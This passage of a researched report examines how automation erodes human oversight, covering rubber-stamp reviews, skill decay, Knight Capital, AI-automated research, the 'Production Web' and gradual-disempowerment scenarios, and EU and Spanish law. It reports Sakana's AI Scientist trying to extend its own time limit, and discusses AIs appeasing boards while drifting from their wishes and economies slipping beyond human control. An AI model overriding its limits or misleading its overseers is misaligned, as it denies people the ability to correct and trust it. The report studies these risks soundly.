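| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But the company measured success by the number of completed changes per engineer, which didn't reflect the decline in human review.

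Programmers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers said they have had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a change with AI, open-source projects usually closed it without any explicit review.

Workers may also stop checking even when they know exactly how good the AI is, and a small increase in the effort a case takes can be enough to cause this. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs that effort against their own stake in the result. Suppose the worker gets 75% of cases right by hand, the AI gets 65% right, and the worker values a right result 14 units more than a wrong one. Handing a case to the AI then lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.4 units, before counting the effort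 saved. If a case takes 1.3 units of effort, a worker who is bad at spotting AI errors does every case by hand. If it takes 1.5 units, the same worker hands over every case and checks none.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines can leave the operators of industrial plants less able to supervise them. Engineers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators have to watch a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly for long periods, and then take over in an emergency with skills they have hardly used. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training.

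Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's plans all day no longer gathers evidence or works through the problem, and so loses the practice that would help them recognise a bad plan. They also lose track of what the system is doing, so they react slowly when it goes wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI help, 795 from before they began using an AI that points out growths in the bowel and 648 from afterwards. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, although each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the fall, and that Budzyń and colleagues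 have published a correction. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed.

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers work with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, add that the AI group gained little speed. The experiment shows people failing to acquire a skill, while the colonoscopy study is about experts losing one, and a company that automates its entry-level work has to worry about both.

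Weak oversight could also make the AI worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. They present this as a risk and don't measure it.

### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

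Fallback skill is people's remaining ability to do or take over the work when the machine fails. Singh and colleagues model a worker who is worse at a task than the AI is when it functions, and ask how much of the work the person must keep doing to maintain their current skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | Share of cases the person works on instead of leaving them to the AI |
| π | Probability that the AI fails |
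| φ | How fast the person learns |
| γ | How fast unused skill fades |

In the model, people learn by working on cases where the AI fails, so learning is proportional to φ × π × h. Skill fades on the cases they leave to the AI, in proportion to γ × (1 − h). The person's skill stays constant when the two are equal, which gives:

**h = γ/(φπ + γ)**

As the AI fails less often, the person gets less practice from each case and has to work on more of them. The middle column below uses invented values, φ = 1 and γ = 0.01.

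| AI fails in | Share of cases the person must work | Share if a case the AI got right teaches a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 9% | 5% |
| 1% of cases | 50% | 8% |
| 0.1% of cases | 91% | 9% |

At the lowest failure rate, someone responsible for all 400 of the shop's weekly refund requests would have to work on 364 of them. At six minutes each, that takes about 36 hours, as much time as the shop saved by letting the chatbot settle refunds of up to $250.

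The last column applies an extension by Bauer, in which people also learn from cases the AI got right. Even if such a case teaches only a tenth as much as a failure, the requirement in the bottom row falls from 91% to 9%. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because people probably learn at least a little from these cases, particularly if they work out the answer before they see the AI's.

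The model also explains why a firm may let workers' skill decline. If workers can't move to another employer, the firm benefits from their skill only when the AI fails. A more reliable AI therefore gives the firm less reason to pay for practice, even though workers then need more practice to keep their skill. When workers can move, firms may compete for them by offering jobs that build skills, but Singh and colleagues find that the practice may then go to the most skilled workers instead of the least. Firms may also hire fewer beginners. Managers at 1,435 German firms expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, and to reduce entry-level hiring more (Rost and Stephany 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*).

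Letting a skill go is sometimes sensible. If the shop's AI fails on one request in a thousand, it fails once every two or three weeks, and the shop could pay those customers. But if the software is down for a week, all 400 requests need a person. The formula depends only on the average failure rate, so it doesn't distinguish between occasional failures and many at once.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

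On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

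Knight did not require a second technician to check installations. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When staff stepped in, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the losses worse.

A check before the market opened would have taken someone a few minutes. Once trading began, Knight was losing about $170,000 a second, and the staff with the authority to intervene didn't understand what they were looking at.

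Stock markets deal with this problem by having software stop trading. American exchanges halt all share trading, usually for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Exchanges introduced these market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, and the halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020. They wouldn't have stopped Knight, because the index hardly moved, but exchanges now also pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too quickly. In both cases software stops trading faster than people could, and people use the pause to find out what is wrong.

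### Meta's product reviews

Meta deliberately slowed the release of new Facebook and Instagram features so that human reviewers could check whether they might violate privacy, harm children, or spread false or violent content. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI, with a list of risks to address before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, such as risks to young people.

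The weak point of the plan NPR described is the questionnaire. The team that wants to launch a feature fills it in, and the answers help determine whether a person looks at the feature. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees a decision should not benefit from its approval. The old process had such a person, outside the product team, who could ask a question that wasn't on the form. An AI may well be better than a busy reviewer, though, at matching a feature against a list of known risks. NPR's report covers a plan, so it can't show whether more harmful features got through.

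### AI companies' own research

AI companies are automating the work of building AI, including some of the checks on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

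A flaw in the code or data that trains a model can spread further than a wrong refund, because it can end up in the model itself. It may be hard to detect there, and removing it means training the model again. The AI may also work around limits that people set. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments exceeded their time limit. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

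*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in ways no human researcher would accept, and researchers freed from writing code could spend the time on checking. Automation could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work to check while companies employ fewer researchers, who know the systems less well. If very few researchers remain, a handful of people could decide to develop something dangerous with almost nobody in a position to object.

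Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The audits would show whether somebody understands the work, but not whether the work is safe. Nobody has tried them at an AI company.

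### Can a false check be worse than none?

A firm may lose little by removing human checks, since many are nominal and people make mistakes too. He and colleagues found some support for this view: while human review thinned out, the share of code changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise. They caution that this measure misses many kinds of defect, including code that will be hard to maintain, but the result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

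A nominal check can even do harm, because other people rely on it. Suppose that 5% of the shop's AI drafts are wrong and a supervisor who reads carefully catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of drafts go out wrong. The shop then adds a first-line reviewer who is rushed and catches only 10% of the errors. If the supervisor now assumes that someone has read the draft properly and catches only half of the remaining errors, 2.25% of drafts go out wrong, more than double the rate with the supervisor alone. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this kind of review "procedural theater" and warns governments against treating it as a safeguard.

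This is a good argument against pretending, but it doesn't show that firms should remove people whenever a check performs badly. Reviewers may miss errors because the firm has doubled their caseload. A reviewer who catches few errors may still be the only person who would refuse a dishonest instruction or notice a bad batch.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect the problem to solve itself as people get used to AI, the way they got used to search engines. A search engine returns results for someone to judge, they argue, whereas an agent acts, often faster than anyone can follow. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as the agents are changing.

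### Checks that people can do well

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for useful oversight. The person must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have time to step in before the damage spreads. Staff at Knight Capital could control the system but lacked the necessary knowledge of it. A supervisor who sees only a refund amount and an "approve" button lacks nearly everything else these conditions require.

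One way to protect judgement is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. The shop could show the specialist the photograph and the courier's record, and reveal the AI's recommendation only after the specialist has noted what probably happened. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs like this in 2021. People relied less on wrong suggestions but also liked the designs less, so a company that chooses software by user ratings may well reject the safer version.

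Whether people keep their skills also depends on how the AI helps them. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students practised mathematics with an AI tutor. Students who used an ordinary chatbot solved more problems during practice, but once they lost access to it, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

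Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and an end to targets that reward reviewers for volume. A firm can watch for warning signs, such as reviews that take no longer when cases become more complex. They acknowledge that this monitoring is also surveillance, and reviewers who know the firm times them can leave a file open without reading it. These measures all take time away from output, on top of the rising cost of paying people to stay vigilant.

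### When can a machine do the checking?

Software checks better than people do when someone can state in advance exactly what counts as wrong. It can compare every refund with the order price, or stop a trading program that exceeds a loss limit, and repetition doesn't make it less reliable. Knight could have used a program to confirm that all eight servers were running the same code.

When a check requires judgement, a second AI can help, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a second AI misses a tenth of those errors. If the second AI is equally likely to miss any error, 0.5% of all cases end up wrong. If half of the errors come from a weakness both systems share, and the second AI catches none of those and misses a tenth of the rest, 2.75% end up wrong. A shared weakness may be why the AI chief executive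 in Anthropic's shop experiment failed to restrain the AI shopkeeper.

A machine reviewer doesn't always reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more code changes, with 14% more comments on each.

Using a model from another company removes some shared weaknesses, but both models may still rely on the same faulty record. If the courier's file lists the parcel as undamaged on arrival, the second AI will probably also conclude that the customer is not owed a refund. To do the specialist's job, it would have to check whether the file is right by contacting the courier or the warehouse.

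## Could many firms automating at once put the economy beyond human control?

The warehouse that the shop's second AI contacts may be automated too, in which case two machines settle the refund. If that works out badly, the shop can go back to using people. Going back would be much harder for a whole economy whose companies had all automated and come to depend on one another. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such an economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted online in March 2021. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to whole societies, retells the story with some changes.

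### The Production Web

The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies that keep human managers start to fall behind. Another program learns to do engineers' work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

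Automated companies then begin to prefer one another as trading partners, because a company that can close a deal in seconds loses time when the other side has to hold a meeting. Firms in materials, construction, electricity, freight and manufacturing end up supplying each other with everything they need, so they can run without any input from other companies. Critch calls this network a "production web".

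For a while, this goes well for almost everyone. Goods become very cheap, and many people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. But auditors can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing" humanity. In the 2021 version, nobody can build a legal case against the companies either, because competition cases mostly depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

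By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't switch them off. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't. Humanity dies out in the 2021 version. In the 2023 version, people may still be able to shut the web down, but doing so would cause decades of hardship and possibly famine.

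Critch and Russell support the story with comparisons. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. People also built the oil industry and now find it hard to regulate. These examples show that a system can do harm that nobody chose, but they are much weaker evidence that automated companies would stop needing customers.

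### Why one firm can't stop it

Critch calls the spread of automation in this story a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step, and robust because it continues if someone drops out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

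He tells the story several times with the parts rearranged. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In a third, they abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies. In a fourth, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. Every version has the same outcome because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster.

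If this is right, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would achieve little. It may even be easier to change the whole group's plans than one member's, as with the walkers. Critch therefore wants agreements that reduce the pressure to compete. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at keeping AI safe.

A robust process can still be slow. Suppose companies run by people have 90% of sales, and the ratio of automated companies' sales to theirs grows by a fixed percentage each year.

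| Yearly growth in the ratio | Years until human-run companies have only 10% of sales |
|---|---|
| 1% | 442 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 10% | 46 |
| 50% | 11 |

The story requires an advantage near the bottom of this table in almost every industry at once. The change would be quicker if human-run companies copied their rivals instead of losing sales to them, which is what most of them do in the story.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a similar argument about companies in 2023. They expect firms that refuse to replace workers with AI to lose to firms that do, and they compare this to natural selection. In their account, the AI systems that spread will be those that give their users an advantage, whether or not they are good for everyone else. People will then hand over more and more work for convenience, until they no longer understand their civilisation well enough to run it.

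### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to the whole of society. Their account doesn't require any AI to seek power or deceive anyone. They begin by asking why economies and governments currently serve people fairly well.

Human control of institutions depends partly on people deliberately steering them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need is easy to overlook because no institution has ever been without it. They call the loss of this need gradual disempowerment.

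The economic argument depends on wages. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI does that work instead, the money no longer goes to them unless governments or owners redistribute it.

Several pressures push companies to replace people with AI. A firm can copy AI for the price of computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers also don't owe AI a minimum wage, safety protections or social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so people may become less competitive before the AI is ready. The call centre that stops training future specialists is a small-scale example.

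People's other means of influence weaken at the same time. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can operate without its workers, and an industry that many people refuse to work in can use AI instead. As AI systems also take over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, human preferences have less and less effect on what the economy produces.

Widespread automation could disempower people in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, most of which serves purposes other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so many people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is very rich. People could get little warning from wages, which rise at first in the paper's simplified simulation and then collapse before automation is complete. However,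 the simulation assumes that the share of tasks left for people falls to zero by a fixed date.

The argument about the state is similar. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police and soldiers won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is some of their best evidence, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that already work may therefore survive even after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes.

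In culture, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

These systems might not correct each other. If the state paid everyone an income once companies had stopped paying wages, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated companies to use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

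### Is the fault in the AI or in the competition?

The main objection to the Production Web came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users want. In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI was doing what the shareholders wanted. He argued that such a company would also automate everything and trade quickly, but would then pay its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work on getting more and tell the board what was going wrong. So if the shareholders ended up with nothing, some AI must not have done what the people it worked for wanted.

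The story's wording makes this objection easy to raise. In the 2021 version, the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers trained to produce good business results, which sounds like misaligned software. Critch and Russell later changed the objective to a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the AI learns by imitating human business leaders. But an AI that imitates leaders' actions may still not pursue their goals.

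Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive meets its board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants but slows the company down. When rivals hold fewer meetings, the board tells its AI to do the same. The AI warns that it will make more decisions the board wouldn't like, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps partly because competition law discourages rivals from making one. On this view, the AI obeyed its instructions, and the failure was that the boards didn't coordinate.

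Christiano was not persuaded. He thinks an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants.

The dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. Christiano would put more effort into making each AI trustworthy, while Critch would put more into agreements between companies. Much depends on how much time the meetings take. If a few days a year are enough to keep an AI on course, hardly any company would lose its market by holding them. But if the AI makes thousands of important decisions a day, real supervision could be ruinously slow. The contracting paradox gives Critch some support, because as the AI improves, a company has to spend more on careful checking for each mistake it finds.

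Christiano's objection is strongest against the end of the story, because shareholders also need oxygen. But AI systems that are each loyal to their company's owners could still do great damage together. Suppose 1,000 companies share a river. Each can earn $1 million by taking water from it, which does $10 million of damage spread equally over the owners of all 1,000. A company's owners bear only $10,000 of the damage it does, so an AI that serves them faithfully takes the water. If every company does this, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $10 million.

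This is an ordinary problem of shared resources, and people have often solved such problems with rules. Loyal AI advisers should make this one easier to solve, because they could warn everyone in advance. So if alignment works, the danger depends mostly on whether owners and governments still have the power to act on the warnings.

### Would owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the theory is convincing only if the AI is misaligned or if power ends up with a few people rather than with nobody. A company's owners keep their shares when software replaces its staff. Shareholders and directors who want to keep their power also have good reason to vote against changes that would take it away.

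Competition could still erode the owners' position if companies that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay their owners. Christiano considered this effect very weak, and a calculation shows when he is right. Suppose everyone earns the same return, the typical owner reinvests 99% of their income, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. The table shows what happens to an owner who spends more than 1% of their income.

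| Share of income reinvested | Owner's wealth, compared with the start | Owner's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,890 times | 69% |
| 80% | 1,710 times | 17% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |

Someone this rich could live very well on 5% of their income, so owners who want to keep their influence would have to give up little. Even the owner who spends half becomes about 100 times richer, so their disempowerment is only relative and involves no hardship. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy, this owner can buy only about 1% as much land as before. Absolute disempowerment could begin this way, although people who already own their homes and farms would be protected.

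If wages disappear, people who start with no assets will have no income to invest, so they would gain nothing from the 10,000-fold increase in the calculation. This supports the view that the more likely result of full automation with obedient AI is extreme inequality among people.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that owners may not get the chance to be patient. They imagine two rival groups that each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible within a week. One group adds the condition that people must stay in charge, and it loses. The argument holds if only the stronger group survives, as might happen in a war. In most markets, though, the second-best company survives, so a small handicap needn't put a company out of business.

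Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee real control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, points out that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A board that must rely on its AI to explain what the AI is doing may be in this position. Fagan's proposal to let directors rely on software in good faith would make that reliance legal.

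### What would a fully automated economy maximise?

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy without human workers or managers. He takes its goal to be the total market value of what people consume. People would steer the economy through their purchases, which he compares to votes.

His model contains a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. Nature supplies some goods, such as land, at a fixed rate. For each good:

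**amount left for consumers = natural supply + amount produced − amount used in production**

No good can have a price below zero. Some goods, such as industrial steel, never reach consumers and so have no market price. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed how to give them "shadow prices", which reflect what they contribute to the goods people buy. In McAllester's version of Kantorovich's result, a production plan can't be improved by any small change if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. A central planner and a crowd of profit-seeking AI agents can therefore arrive at the same plan.

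Suppose an economy has 100 units of electricity a day and consumers buy only coffee machines, at $50 each. Making a unit of steel takes 2 units of electricity, and making a coffee machine takes a unit of steel and 3 more units of electricity. The economy can make 20 machines a day, worth $1,000. The shadow prices are $10 for electricity and $20 for steel, and at these prices both processes break even. A data centre that used a unit of electricity for calculations that helped no consumer would lose $10, so it would not run.

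A closed production web that used scarce resources and sent nothing to people would lose money for the same reason. In this model, Critch's story can't happen as long as the economy keeps its goal. McAllester leaves open whether the economy would keep it, and asks whether the automated pursuit of this goal might develop weaknesses as the economy changes. His model can't be used to answer that question because it describes a single moment, without investment or growth, while the companies in the Production Web go wrong over years of reinvestment.

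In these equations, nobody earns wages and every process breaks even, so the whole $1,000 goes to whoever owns the electricity. If ten people own equal shares, each can spend $100 a day, and the economy makes what they want. If one person receives $910 and the others $10 each, that person decides 91% of what the economy produces. McAllester acknowledges that the rich get more votes in such a system, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. He then sets fairness aside for the rest of the paper.

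The model also leaves out anything people need but don't buy. Nobody pays for oxygen, so it has no price, and the economy's goal in this model gives no reason to preserve it. Some of the resources that run out at the end of Critch's story are of this kind. A government could put a price on them, but only if it still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues would add that purchases are a poor guide to what people want if AI systems have learned to shape those wants.

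### Would governments and the public let it happen?

Another reply under Critch's post was that a handful of governments control a large share of the world's economy and are willing to regulate companies, and even to invade small countries, for much smaller reasons than human survival. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time, and they are few enough to bargain with one another. Critch thought the governments might fail. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. The figure is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

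In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. People form opinions about a technology, organise against it and change its course. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could alone cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

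This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Opposition might slow automation or lead to conflict in which each side automates faster. Jedlička aims to widen the range of possible futures and doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that states with advanced surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect.

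The slow pace of replacement is another reason for doubt. In November 2026 only about a fifth of customer service leaders had cut staff because of AI, even though customer service is unusually well suited to it. At this pace people would have years to notice a problem and respond. Critch and Russell think gradual change is also dangerous, because it never gives people an obvious moment to act together. They may be right, but if fast and slow adoption are both threats, their theory is hard to test by looking at the pace of adoption and needs other evidence.

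### What have people observed and measured?

| Step in the argument | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software takes over managers' work | Platforms such as Uber already use it to allocate and evaluate work, and Block is trying to replace managers' reports |
| Automated companies prefer to trade with each other | Critch and Russell illustrate this with fiction and give no data |
| Labour's share of income falls towards zero | Kulveit and colleagues report a stable share of about 60% in the United States for over a century |
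| States that don't need their citizens' taxes listen to them less | Some oil-rich states fit this, and others don't |
| People can't reverse the change | Some companies that cut customer service staff have rehired |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 is similar to the second measure, but it covers only one company, in the industry where one would expect AI to take over first.

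Several papers from 2026 try to measure or model disempowerment, mostly in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for it in people's real conversations with chatbots, and doesn't count following an AI's advice as a problem in itself. This is relevant to the economy because people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than people's own work did, the economy could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs.

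*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who relies on an AI adviser:

**disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve**

It measures both against the goals the person had at the start. If a shop owner could have earned $100,000 a year alone and can now expect $80,000, the index is $20,000. The paper leaves changes in the person's goals for later work, so the index doesn't cover the cultural part of the argument, in which AI changes what people want.

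*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who delegate work to AI and lose their skills. In the model, people suddenly become dependent when AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, and this dependence is very slow to reverse. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. The exact figure deserves little trust, because the model by Singh and colleagues can give values from 5% to 91% for a similar quantity, depending on its assumptions. *The enrichment paradox* also relies on the disputed Polish colonoscopy results.

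None of these measures shows whether a loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they lose it for good, and notes that dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. A shop owner who lets AI make every decision has little influence, but can get it back by hiring a human manager. If the shop's suppliers, bank and courier all refused to deal with anyone slower than a machine, hiring a manager would no longer help.

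## Can law keep people in the process?

A government that wants to keep people in the process would do better to act while companies can still go back to using people. It can require a person at a certain step, make companies pay for their machines' mistakes, or make it harder to dismiss workers. Such laws exist as of late 2026, but many are too new for anyone to measure their effect.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

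Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses borrowers, selects job applicants or evaluates employees. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to publish technical standards. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply,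 and much therefore depends on what counts as oversight under them.

The rules will cover a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. This rewards companies that deploy early and leave the design alone, though few may manage this because AI products change so often. The amending regulation also weakened a duty that extends to ordinary AI systems. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

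Refund decisions aren't on the high-risk list, so the Act won't require anyone at the online shop to read a refusal, even after 2027. It also doesn't protect the regional manager's phone call about a doubtful sales figure. The Act would apply if the shop used AI to evaluate its refund staff, so it does more to protect workers from being judged by unsupervised software than from being replaced by software.

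### Decisions made "solely" by software

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. It is unclear whether refusing a $400 refund is serious enough to count.

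The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who changes nothing, but courts have looked at what that person does. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for possible fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the staff's part to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. This is some of the best evidence that a legal requirement can still apply when a company adds a nominal reviewer. However, the drivers had the support of a union, which a customer complaining about a broken product would not have.

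The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights organisation, says the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

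### The right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), forbids companies from making a chatbot or answering machine the only way to reach them. A customer can ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same call or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, get in touch the same working day.

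The law covers companies with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. It also covers basic services such as water, electricity and transport, whatever the company's size. Telecoms companies have a weaker duty. They must provide a person "in the last instance" but don't have to provide a supervisor. Most companies must publish a yearly outside audit of their service, and they have to prove that they complied. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, so there is no evidence yet of what it achieves.

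The three-minute target could preserve more jobs than the work requires. Suppose 40 of the shop's customers ask for a person each week, at random times over 40 opening hours, and each call takes about ten minutes, for a total of less than seven hours of work. A single worker would answer only about 87% of the calls within three minutes, because some customers ring while the worker is busy. The shop needs two people on duty to reach 95%. But ten such shops that shared a call centre would need only five people instead of 20. People who answer for ten shops are also less likely to notice that one warehouse has packed a batch badly.

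The article that creates the right to reach a person also doesn't require that person to have the power to change a decision. A worker who can only read out the chatbot's refusal would satisfy it. The right also helps only customers who ask for a person, and someone who believes a chatbot's false statement that their claim is invalid may never ask.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Companies would also have to give 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad.

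### What Air Canada had to pay

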